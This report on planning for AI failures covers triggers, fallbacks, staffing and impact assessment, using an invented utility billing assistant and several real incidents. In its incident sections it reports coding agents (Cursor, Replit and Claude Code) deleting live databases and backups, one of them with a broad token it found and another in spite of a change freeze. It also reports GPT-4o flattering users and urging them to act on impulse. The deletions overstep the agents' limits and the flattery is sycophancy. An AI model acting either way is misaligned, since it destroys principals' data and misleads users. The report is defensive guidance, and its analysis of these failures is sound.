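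In Chang and colleagues' survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI. This is consistent with Owens and colleagues' finding that many professions had a part in AI but nobody claimed the maintenance work. An organisation can avoid leaving that work unclaimed by naming one person to receive each alarm and writing down the triggers. An example in *SMART* (2026), a template for documenting clinical AI, calls for a quarterly review, and for a new validation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the frequency of the condition changes by more than 10%.

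Hospitals now have much more AI to monitor. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, and that 32% had a chatbot for patients. The 79% that reported monitoring in 2024 were describing predictive models. A hospital can compare a predictive model's scores with what later happened to the patient, but it can check a chatbot's advice only if somebody reads the conversation.

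## What should happen when a limit is crossed or an output is unexpected?

Suppose the utility's weekly check of 400 answers finds 12 wrong ones, enough to trigger an alert. The clerk who counted them may not know whether to switch the assistant off, whom to ask first, or who would answer customers instead. A contingency plan settles these questions before anyone has to answer them in a hurry.

### What goes into a plan

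The plan starts with triggers, and each should be a fact that a clerk can check, such as twelve errors in 400 answers. "A serious decline in quality" is a poor trigger because two people could disagree about whether it has happened.

The utility should next name a person who may stop the system without asking permission, and a deputy for nights and holidays. A needless stop usually does less harm than a late one. A staff answer costs $4.90 more than one from the assistant, so a day's suspension costs the utility about $5,950, while bad advice about a disconnection notice could put a customer in hospital. The danger has passed by the time the system is restarted, so the utility should then require a second signature from someone outside the project, as it did for the launch.

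The person in charge needs a range of responses between doing nothing and switching everything off, and a fallback to take over the work. Neither of these corrects the wrong answers that customers have already received. If the assistant's error rate rises to 3%, about 470 wrong answers go out on average before the alarm sounds, and the latest sample contains only about a dozen of them. The company should decide beforehand how staff will find the other affected customers, who will write to them, and what it will pay them.

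Staff should copy the records before they repair anything, since a repair can overwrite the evidence. For each suspect answer, they need the whole conversation, the documents the assistant looked up, the versions of the model and prompt, the settings and the confidence score. For an agent, they also need a log of every action. Staff then work out the cause and put the system back into service only when it meets conditions the company wrote down before the failure.

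NIST asks for most of this in its Playbook. For Manage 2.3, which covers previously unknown risks, it suggests regularly reviewed response plans, a way for people to report harm, and a check that contingency processes for mission-critical systems work. For Manage 2.4, it adds thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system, backup systems, root-cause analysis, criteria for redeployment, and preserving material for forensic, regulatory and legal review. Manage 4.3 covers communication with those affected. NIST also notes that a system can depart from its intended use without raising the risk, so an unexpected output calls for an investigation but doesn't always justify a shutdown.

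### Responses from mildest to strongest

Suppose staff read the 12 wrong answers and find that most concern a new prepayment tariff. (This example is invented too.) The assistant answers 600 questions a week about the tariff and gets 160 wrong, which accounts for the whole rise from 1.2% to 3%. The company could respond in six ways:

| Response | Extra cost per week | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
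| Block questions about the tariff | $2,940 | The filter will miss some of them |
| Have staff approve every answer | $42,500 | Customers wait for a reader |
| Return to an earlier version | Little, if the company kept it | Old faults come back |
| Switch to a page that looks up prices and due dates | About $25,000, if it handles 40% of questions | It can't deal with unusual questions |
| Suspend the assistant | $41,650 | Every customer waits for staff |
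| Retire the assistant | $41,650, permanently | The company loses what it spent on the project |

Blocking the tariff is by far the best choice here. If staff get their usual 3% of the 600 questions wrong, they will give 18 wrong answers and the assistant will give about 95 on everything else, which cuts the weekly total from 255 to 113. Suspending the assistant would cost 14 times as much and, at the same 3%, leave the total at 255. Staff might do better than 3% on these questions, since the harder ones already go to them. Even so, a company that switches the system off at every alarm can pay a lot for little improvement.

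At $5 a check, having staff approve every answer costs more than having them write every answer, although approval looks like a mild response. Approval suits a small class of important outputs, such as the 85 or so answers a week about disconnection and safety. Staff already read these, so reading them before the customer does adds only a delay.

Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if an update introduced the fault. The company has to restore the old prompt, price rules and confidence cut-off along with the old model, because nobody has tested the old model with the new cut-off. The price list, however, has to stay current.

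Suspending the system makes sense when errors follow no pattern, or when a fault could endanger people across many topics. NIST recommends working out beforehand what depends on the system. For instance, if the utility's phone menu sends callers to the assistant, they won't be able to reach anyone after the assistant is switched off until somebody changes the menu.

Under Govern 1.7, an organisation needs a procedure for retiring a system without creating new risks. The utility would have to keep the conversations that customers may still complain about and end the supplier's access to its data. It would also have to cancel the passwords of any agent, because a forgotten agent with working passwords could do damage years later.

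### What AI can borrow from continuity planning

Computer departments have planned for outages for decades. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* sets out seven steps: write a policy, analyse the impact of a disruption, put preventive measures in place, choose recovery strategies, write the plan, test it and train people, and keep it up to date. *Contingency Planning for Information Systems* (Radack, 2010) summarises the three phases of a response: staff activate the plan and notify people, recover the service by temporary means such as manual work, and test the restored system before it returns to normal use.

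NIST's guide also defines three related measures of time. The *maximum tolerable downtime* is the longest interruption of a service that its owner will accept. The *recovery time objective* is how soon a system must be running again. It must be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime because staff also need time to clear the backlog. The *recovery point objective* is how much recent data the organisation can accept losing, so an objective of one day requires daily backups.

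The utility might decide that an ordinary billing question can wait two working days, but a question about a disconnection notice can wait only an hour. It could then aim to have a fallback running within four hours for billing questions and 15 minutes for disconnection questions. These targets should apply to restoring the service, because repairing the model may take much longer. A technician can estimate how long it takes to replace a broken server, but nobody can guarantee when they will find out why a model misquotes a tariff. A working fallback lets staff investigate for as long as they need.

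Backups are less helpful for AI than for a broken server. Restoring a server works if the backup predates the fault, but a model may have had its fault since launch, so every saved copy may have it too. Agents also leave their mistakes in other systems. Suppose the utility's agent for disputed bills posts wrong credits for two weeks before anyone notices. Yesterday's backup of the billing system contains nearly all of them, and restoring one from two weeks ago would erase the real payments customers have made since. Staff have to reverse the credits individually, which requires a complete log. The agent's spending cap of $1,000 a day would limit the total to $14,000.

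Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the fault. If the assistant gives a particular wrong answer 2% of the time, they have to repeat the question 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing it again. If the supplier has replaced the model in the meantime, they may never see it. A company that won't restore the system until it knows the cause could therefore wait forever. If the cause remains unknown, the company can narrow the system's operating range, restore it for a tenth of customers at first, and check many more of the answers.

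### A one-page plan for the billing assistant

In this invented plan, either the duty manager or the deputy may restrict or suspend the assistant without anyone else's approval. Restarting it after a suspension also requires the head of complaints' signature. Staff copy the conversations, versions and settings before any repair.

| | Audit alarm | One dangerous answer | Outage at the model supplier |
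|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 12 errors in the weekly 400, or a CUSUM total of 6 | Any report of an answer that could endanger someone | One request in ten fails for ten minutes |
| First step | Read all the errors the same day | Phone the customer at once | Call the supplier's emergency number |
| Restriction | Block the topic at fault. If there is none, return to the last version, or suspend | Block disconnection and safety questions | Switch the assistant off |
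| Fallback | Staff answer the blocked questions | Staff answer by phone | Lookup page within 15 minutes; staff take urgent questions first |
| Messages | Send the right answer to everyone who asked about the topic since the last good audit | Contact others who asked something similar | Post the expected waiting time on the website |
| Return to service | 149 new test questions on the topic without an error | 300 new test questions on the topic without a dangerous answer | One hour without failures, and a pass on the short daily test |

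After a dangerous answer, the plan blocks the assistant only from answering disconnection and safety questions. The company's limit for dangerous answers is 1 in 10,000. An assistant exactly at that limit, with 8,500 answers a week, would give at least one dangerous answer in about 57% of weeks, so suspending the whole assistant each time would keep it switched off for much of the year. The narrower restriction sends about 85 more questions a week to staff and costs about $417. The plan still allows a full suspension if the duty manager finds that the same fault could affect other topics.

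When the audit alarm goes off, the company writes to everyone who asked about the topic, because finding the customers who received wrong answers is expensive. Over two weeks, 1,200 people would have asked about the prepayment tariff and 320 would have received a wrong answer. Marking all 1,200 answers would cost $6,000. Sending everyone the correct price costs almost nothing and also reaches customers whose wrong answers a marker would have missed. Staff still have to deal individually with any customers who have already paid too much or incurred a late fee.

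The last condition for an outage is useful even when the assistant itself had no fault, because a supplier under pressure may bring back a different version of the model. The daily test on questions with known answers would probably catch a large change.

### When the supplier fails

The billing assistant runs on a rented model, so the utility must also plan for the third-party failures that Govern 6.2 covers. For Manage 3.1, NIST suggests verifying contingency processes for mission-critical third-party systems and retiring any system whose risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance. It also lists warning signs, such as an inconsistent release schedule or sparse documentation.

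When a supplier withdraws a model, the utility gets more warning than it would for an outage but has more work to do. It has to repeat the launch test, the choice of cut-off and the silent trial with the replacement before the announced withdrawal date. If this takes six weeks and the contract promises four weeks' notice, the utility will have to choose between an untested model and no assistant. The plan can also no longer include returning to the old model as a response.

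A second supplier can serve as a fallback, but it helps less if both suppliers rely on the same infrastructure. Suppose each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year (0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours). If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud provider that both use, they are down together for at least 22 hours a year. The utility should therefore ask both suppliers where their models run.

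It should check its own services in the same way. The assistant, the second model that marks its answers, and a tool that helps staff write replies may all depend on one supplier. A single outage would then remove the assistant, part of its monitoring and part of its fallback. Listing the services by supplier would take an afternoon and show any such shared dependence.

A reserve model also needs regular tests. If the utility tests it only once, at purchase, both the tariffs and the model may have changed by the time staff need it. Running the fixed test set on it every month would be an easy precaution.

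### Two failures and their timelines

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and engineers took about 24 hours to finish so that the service stayed stable.

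OpenAI therefore had a mild response, a stronger one, an earlier version to return to, and people with the authority to act on a Sunday night. About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback, and OpenAI took more than half of that time to notice the problem. It lacked a trigger for its responses. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but test scores were good and users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI went ahead.

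The trial was a poor check on this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. Asking users whether they liked the result measured much the same thing as those ratings. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also admitted that it had communicated poorly by not announcing the update in advance. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention trying to contact users who had acted on the model's encouragement.

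A year later, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, the agent was Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that credentials didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds. PocketOS lost three months of reservations and the backups stored on the same volume.

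In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains Railway's side. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole account, though Railway also offered narrower ones. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted immediately and made the remaining backups look unavailable.

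Railway's first replies indicated that it couldn't recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). An account in the AI Incident Database adds that Railway still couldn't confirm whether recovery was possible more than 30 hours after the deletion. On April 26, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, announced that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and that the data was back within 30 minutes. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a fire in a data centre.

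An independent backup, the most important part of a plan, existed, but PocketOS didn't know about it and couldn't quickly reach anyone who did. The repair took half an hour, after more than a day of uncertainty. A supplier's emergency number and a rehearsed recovery might have prevented most of the disruption. Prevention was missing too, since the agent needed no approval to delete a volume and the token gave it far more access than its task required. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. Abdelwahab's general advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The facts come mainly from the two companies, each of which had reason to stress the other's mistakes, but they agree on the token, the missing delay and the recovery.

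Two similar losses suggest that PocketOS was not just unlucky. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although the user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes. No software enforced the freeze. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how, during a server migration, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the live infrastructure and backups of Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online learning community DataTalks.Club.

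These cases also show that leaving dangerous tools out of an agent's reach may not be enough. The utility's agent for disputed bills has no tool for deleting records, but an agent that can run commands on a computer may find a password there and use it to delete them. The company has to keep such passwords off the agent's machine and store backups in an account that the agent's passwords can't open.

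### Gaps in existing guidance

Established guidance on incidents deals mainly with cyberattacks. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced NIST's 2012 guide. It links incident response to all six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) because NIST thinks response should be part of an organisation's whole operation (NIST, 2025). A deployer can reuse much of this guidance, including its advice on dividing roles and preserving evidence. But the guide covers threats to the security of information and systems, and an assistant can misquote a tariff without any breach of security.

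*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's May 2026 workshop, proposed distinguishing attacks on AI systems from harm caused by AI misuse or malfunction. Attacks include model theft and the poisoning of training data. Misuse and malfunction include hallucinations, sycophancy and operational failures in critical infrastructure. NIST plans separate work on each category, and its recommendations on misuse and malfunction will concentrate on national security and public safety. Ordinary deployers may therefore have to wait for help with malfunctions such as wrong bills, which seldom affect public safety.

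The workshop's report, IR 8621, describes participants' views and doesn't measure how well organisations are prepared. NIST's areas for further work include monitoring and collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and new resources to help model developers prepare. The PocketOS case involved all three areas. PocketOS, the makers of Cursor, Anthropic and Railway all had a part in it. Railway could see the command that deleted the data, but explaining why the agent issued it would require the agent's records and perhaps help from Anthropic. Four days after the deletion, Railway had published a detailed explanation, while Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

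For the most capable agents, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends severity criteria, drills, attention to near-misses and checks before an agent resumes work. These measures are all voluntary.

### Planning for failures nobody has foreseen

The main advantage of planning by consequence is that an AI system can go wrong in too many ways to list, but only a few things can happen to the organisation and its customers as a result. Nobody at PocketOS is likely to have written a plan for a coding agent finding a token and deleting a volume, but a plan for losing the live database, which many companies have, would have served just as well. Ordinary contingency planning already works this way. In the impact analysis that Radack describes, an organisation identifies the functions a system supports and then the consequences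 of a disruption, whatever caused it.

The utility could begin with five consequences:

- many customers have wrong information
- a customer is in danger
- private data has reached the wrong person
- money has gone to the wrong accounts
- nobody can tell which answers are right

The first steps depend on the consequence. If the agent has posted incorrect credits, staff stop it from posting more, list every credit since the last correct balance, and reverse the wrong ones. They can do this before they know whether the cause was a model update, an attacker or a faulty meter. They need to know the cause later, to decide when the agent may post credits again.

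This approach fails if nobody has thought of the consequence. Before April 2025, few companies would have listed "users receive too much encouragement". So a plan also needs a trigger for anything odd. At the utility, any employee could report a strange answer to the duty manager, who would have to look into it within a working day and record the decision. The testers who found GPT-4o slightly off had no measurement to back them up, but under a rule like this they could have started an investigation without one. Most of these reports won't reveal a problem, so the company should limit the work each one requires. The company can also get ideas from near-misses at other organisations. NIST encourages organisations to share theirs with incident databases and with others that run similar systems.

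Drills reveal faults in the plan. In the cheapest kind, a tabletop exercise, someone describes a failure, such as an assistant that has been telling customers to ignore disconnection notices since Friday, and the people named in the plan explain what they would do and whom they would call. This can uncover a wrong phone number or two managers who each thought the other was in charge, but it can't show whether the lookup page can handle the traffic or how long it takes to restore a backup. Radack recommends testing in conditions as close to real operation as possible.

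The utility could test its fallback by switching the assistant off for an hour on a quiet morning. If that sent 100 questions to staff, it would cost about $490. It could also put an invented dangerous answer into the weekly sample and measure how long the duty manager's phone takes to ring. Some software companies go further and cause failures at random. The Playbook's references include Chaos Monkey, a Netflix tool that randomly shuts down parts of a live service so that engineers have to build systems that survive the loss. An equivalent for AI would make the main model unavailable without warning. A company should try that only after its fallback has passed several planned tests, because real customers would be affected.

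Radack also advises training people at least once a year, and well enough that they can do their part without the plan, which they may not have in the first hours of a disruption. The utility should sometimes run a drill without the plan, the duty manager or the lookup page, since any of them could be unavailable in a real failure.

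## Can people take over when the system fails?

Apart from the lookup page, every fallback in the utility's plan depends on people. Clerks read the riskiest answers, take over blocked topics, and answer every question if the duty manager suspends the assistant. The plan fails if the clerks don't notice the errors, can no longer do the work well, or if there are too few of them.

NIST covers the people around a system mainly in two subcategories. Under Map 3.4, an organisation defines, assesses and documents how it keeps operators proficient with the AI system's performance and trustworthiness. Under Map 3.5, it does the same for human oversight. Neither covers whether operators could do the job without the system, or how many operators there should be. A company with ten well-trained clerks could satisfy both even if its contingency plan needs 29.

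### Do people notice the failure?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. A clerk may approve a wrong price because an AI assistant wrote it, or fail to check for errors because no alarm went off.

In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch's team at University Hospital Cologne gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

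Experience helped the radiologists, but not enough. The utility's clerks may find it even harder to stay alert because they see fewer mistakes. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the experiment were wrong, so the radiologists had many chances to become suspicious. In a normal week, a clerk who reads the assistant's answers finds a mistake in about one of every 83.

This weakens the case for having staff approve every answer. If the assistant's error rate rises to 3%, it gives 255 wrong answers a week. Clerks who catch 60% of them let through 102, the same number that reach customers in a normal week without staff approval. Clerks who catch 20% let through 204, and the company pays $42,500 a week for their work.

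The company can estimate what share of wrong answers its clerks catch by using the known wrong answers it already adds to the weekly sample. For the 85 or so weekly answers about disconnection and safety, it could also have clerks work out the right answer before they see the assistant's. This takes longer, but it keeps clerks from relying on the assistant's answer to form their own.

### Can they still do the work?

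The best-known evidence that people may do worse without AI once they are used to it comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge their work by the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) studied whether regular use of AI improves or weakens doctors' skills. Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that four Polish centres began using AI routinely in late 2021, and that the researchers compared examinations without AI before and after that change, between September 2021 and March 2022. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 procedures, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%).

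The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, as its 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points (HMP Global Learning Network). In an analysis that accounted for patients' age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma. A comment published alongside the study calls it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025).

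Budzyń and colleagues write only that AI might have a negative effect on doctors' behaviour. The study compared different patients before and after AI was introduced, and had no comparison group of doctors who never got it. A heavier workload or a change in the reasons for referral could also have lowered the detection rate. The rate depends heavily on the patients, since the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over as in younger people. The researchers could adjust for age, but not for unrecorded differences between patients.

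The timing also fits poorly with a loss of skill. Very experienced doctors would have had to lose part of their ability within a few months while still practising it. They kept practising because, after the AI arrived, the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it. A change in attention seems more plausible to me. Doctors who expect software to point out growths may search less carefully when it is off.

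 Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told reporters that the result was a surprise and suspected overreliance on AI, according to Rogelberg (2025).

The right remedy depends on what caused the drop, since practice can restore a skill but may do little for attention. The size of the drop matters more for a contingency plan. If the drop is real, the lower detection rate applies to patients on any day the AI is down.

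The utility measured its clerks' 3% error rate when they still answered every question. After two years with the assistant, they would mostly have handled the hard ones, and some would never have done the job without it. Suppose their error rate on ordinary questions has risen to 5% (an invented figure, like the others for this company). If the duty manager suspends an assistant that is wrong on 3% of its 8,500 answers, the clerks will make 425 errors where the assistant would have made 255. The company would be paying $41,650 a week for a worse service. The old 3% is still the right baseline for judging the assistant, but the contingency plan needs the clerks' current error rate.

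### Are there enough of them?

A clerk who takes six minutes per question and works 35 hours a week can answer 350 questions a week. The 1,500 questions that the assistant usually hands over each week require between four and five clerks, and all 10,000 would require about 29. Suppose the company keeps ten clerks, who can answer 3,500.

| Situation | Questions for staff each week | Clerks needed | Left unanswered by ten clerks |
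|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 1,500 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Prepayment tariff blocked | 2,100 | 6 | 0 |
| Assistant hands over 40% of questions | 4,000 | 11.4 | 500 |
| Assistant suspended, lookup page working | 6,600 | 18.9 | 3,100 |
| Assistant suspended, no lookup page | 10,000 | 28.6 | 6,500 |

Ten clerks can cope with a blocked topic, but not with a full suspension. As the third row shows, a change in the questions that makes the assistant less confident can also overload the staff, even while the assistant is still running and its answers are accurate.

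The company wanted ordinary questions to wait no more than two working days. During a full suspension, 2,000 questions arrive each working day and the clerks answer 700, so the queue grows by 1,300 a day. After little more than a day, a new question faces a two-day wait. The lookup page delays this by only about a day. Customers who get no answer also ask again. If they repeat half of the 6,500 questions left unanswered after a five-day week, 13,250 questions arrive the following week instead of 10,000.

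A one-hour drill would reveal none of this. If staff receive 100 questions during the drill, ten clerks can answer all of them within the hour.

The plan therefore has to set the order in which clerks answer questions. Questions about disconnection and safety should come first. There are about 100 of these a week, or ten hours' work, so the clerks can always answer them. Questions where a delay costs the customer money, such as a disputed payment due on Friday, should come next. General enquiries can wait, but customers should get an honest estimate of how long. The website also needs a simple menu for sorting the questions, because the assistant can't sort them while it is switched off.

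### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote employee and wait for confirmation before going.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog and added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

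According to a timeline Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission, some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other vehicles. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

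*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the effect on emergency services. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because refusing new passengers didn't move cars that were already stuck. The agency concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

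Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars behaved as their designers intended, but too many did so at once.

In this invented example, a blackout overwhelms a company's remote assistants. The company runs 800 cars. Each normally needs help once every two hours, and each request takes one minute to answer. About seven assistants are busy at any moment, so having 12 seems sufficient. During the blackout, each moving car needs help every ten minutes. Twelve assistants can answer 720 requests an hour, which is enough to keep only 120 cars moving. The other 680 are stopped in the road, each waiting nearly an hour for an answer.

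Stranded robotaxis can also block other robotaxis. Stanford CIS describes such jams and notes that remote assistance may struggle to clear them if it treats each car as independent, because some cars have to move before others can.

Planners who look only at normal weeks will miss this risk. Chance alone moves the utility's weekly handovers up or down by about 36, roughly a tenth of one clerk's work, so ten clerks could look more than sufficient for years. But a single cause that affects every question, such as an outage at the model's supplier, would send all 10,000 to the clerks. The company should size its fallback for the largest failure that a single cause could produce.

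### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo told the commission that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. These changes address the cause of the surge, but Waymo doesn't say how much they reduce requests. Cars that send fewer requests also lose some of the protection that the confirmations gave.

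At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the calculation above with real numbers.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance, Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was already working on rules, which it had put out for comment in April 2025, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It adopted them a year later. The rules require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency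 zone within two minutes of receiving a message. They also allow the DMV to limit the size of a fleet, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

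The rules are weaker on staffing. California DMV's January 2026 draft, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, would require a company to describe how it decides how many remote agents must be available, but the section sets no minimum. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the adopted rules, applies the section on remote assistants to commercial services too. In comments on the draft rules, SFMTA asked for monthly reports on how often companies meet the 30-second standard, because the draft didn't require any. If nobody measures response times, companies could easily miss the standard in the situations it is meant for.

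San Francisco also asked the Public Utilities Commission to require emergency plans scaled to fleet size and exercises to test them. Waymo saw no safety issue from the outage for the commission to address in that proceeding. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposed decision from September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and other subjects, but has no section on emergency plans.

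### What makes a human fallback stronger

The utility could have each clerk answer 20 ordinary questions a week without the assistant. For ten clerks, this would cost about $980 more than leaving the questions to the assistant. Marking the answers would cost another $1,000 and give the utility a current error rate for clerks working without the assistant.

The evidence for practice is mixed. In 2014, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well even if they rarely did so, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. This suggests that clerks should practise deciding which rule applies to an unusual bill, as well as looking up prices. But practice may not be enough, because the Polish doctors regularly worked without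 AI and their detection rate still fell.

Rotating clerks between answering, checking and work in other departments gives more people experience with billing and breaks up monotonous work. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people who watched a dial for rare signals missed more of them after the first half-hour, which is a good reason to keep checking shifts short. The experiments don't show that rotation maintains billing skills.

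Reserve staff would provide enough people, but they are expensive. At $5 an answer, a clerk costs $1,750 a week. Another 19 would cost $33,250, about 80% of what the assistant saves on answering questions, so few companies would keep them idle. Employees in other departments who have trained on billing are cheaper. A company could also use an outside call centre, but if the centre's other clients rent the same model, they will all need it on the same day if the model fails. Recruitment may also be slow, since Rao and colleagues list hiring an AI-ready workforce among the obstacles to monitoring.

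A company without reserve staff may end up using somebody else's. In San Francisco, firefighters had to move a stopped Waymo at the substation where the power cut began. City officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that removing disabled cars relied too much on first responders.

Fallbacks that need no person are the cheapest way to reduce the shortage. The utility's lookup page reduces the number of clerks needed from 29 to 19. The company could also pause late fees and disconnections automatically whenever it suspends the assistant, so that a late answer does less harm. Similarly, a driverless car can pull over and park instead of waiting at the junction, as Waymo directed its fleet to do after pausing the service. But a lookup page can't detect that someone asking about a due date depends on powered medical equipment, so the company still has to keep a clerk free for that call.

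## How are effects on users assessed?

Clerks often notice things that customers don't ask about. Suppose 4% of the 8,500 customers whom the utility's assistant answers each week are struggling to pay, and clerks used to offer half of them a payment plan. (These figures are invented, like the others for this company.) If the assistant states only the due date, 170 customers a week miss that offer. That is more than the 102 who get a wrong answer, but the weekly audit would mark almost all of the 170 answers as correct.

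Measuring accuracy misses other effects too. The assistant requires a login, which excludes people without internet access. Customers who can always ask the assistant may stop checking their bills and miss a mistake they would once have caught. Only billing staff use the agent for disputed bills, but customers bear the cost when it refuses a credit.

Under NIST's subcategories on people, an organisation estimates effects on users (Map 5.1), gathers regular feedback (Map 5.2), and lets people report problems and appeal outcomes (Measure 3.3). The feedback should also cover effects that nobody foresaw.

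### Working through an impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is the main international guidance on AI impact assessments. ISO (2025) describes it as a way to identify, evaluate and document how AI systems may affect individuals, groups and society. It is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, and it covers a system's foreseeable applications as well as the planned one. ISO recommends carrying out assessments from design through to monitoring after launch, and updating them as needed. An organisation can include these assessments in the management system it runs under ISO/IEC 42001.

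The utility would start by listing everyone the assistant could affect, including people who will never use it. For each group, it writes down what could happen, how likely and how bad that is, whether anyone could undo it, and what the company will change. Part of its assessment might look like this:

| Who | Effect | Likelihood | Severity | Can it be undone? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
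| Customers struggling to pay | No offer of a payment plan | 170 a week | Late fees, growing debt | Mostly, if found early | Hand over anyone with an overdue balance |
| Spanish speakers | More wrong answers | 12% of answers in the first test | Usually small sums | Usually | Keep staff on these questions until the assistant passes its own test in Spanish |
| Users of powered medical equipment | Bad advice about disconnection | Limit of 1 in 10,000 answers | Possibly fatal | No | Staff read these answers before they go out |
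| People who can't log in | Longer waits on the phone | Near certain if clerks leave | Varies | Partly | Keep a phone line with a maximum wait |
| Clerks | 19 of 29 lose their jobs | Certain if the company keeps ten | High | Rarely | Train some for other departments and keep them as reserves |
| All customers who log in | Answers at any hour | Certain | A benefit | – | – |

As with its error limits, the company shouldn't merge everything into one score. Multiplying likelihood by severity would also leave out whether the harm is permanent. It makes more sense to address serious, irreversible harms first, even if they are unlikely, and then the most common ones. Some changes are cheap. If the company can identify all 340 customers who are struggling to pay by their overdue balances, handing them over takes about a week of one clerk's time and costs about $1,670.

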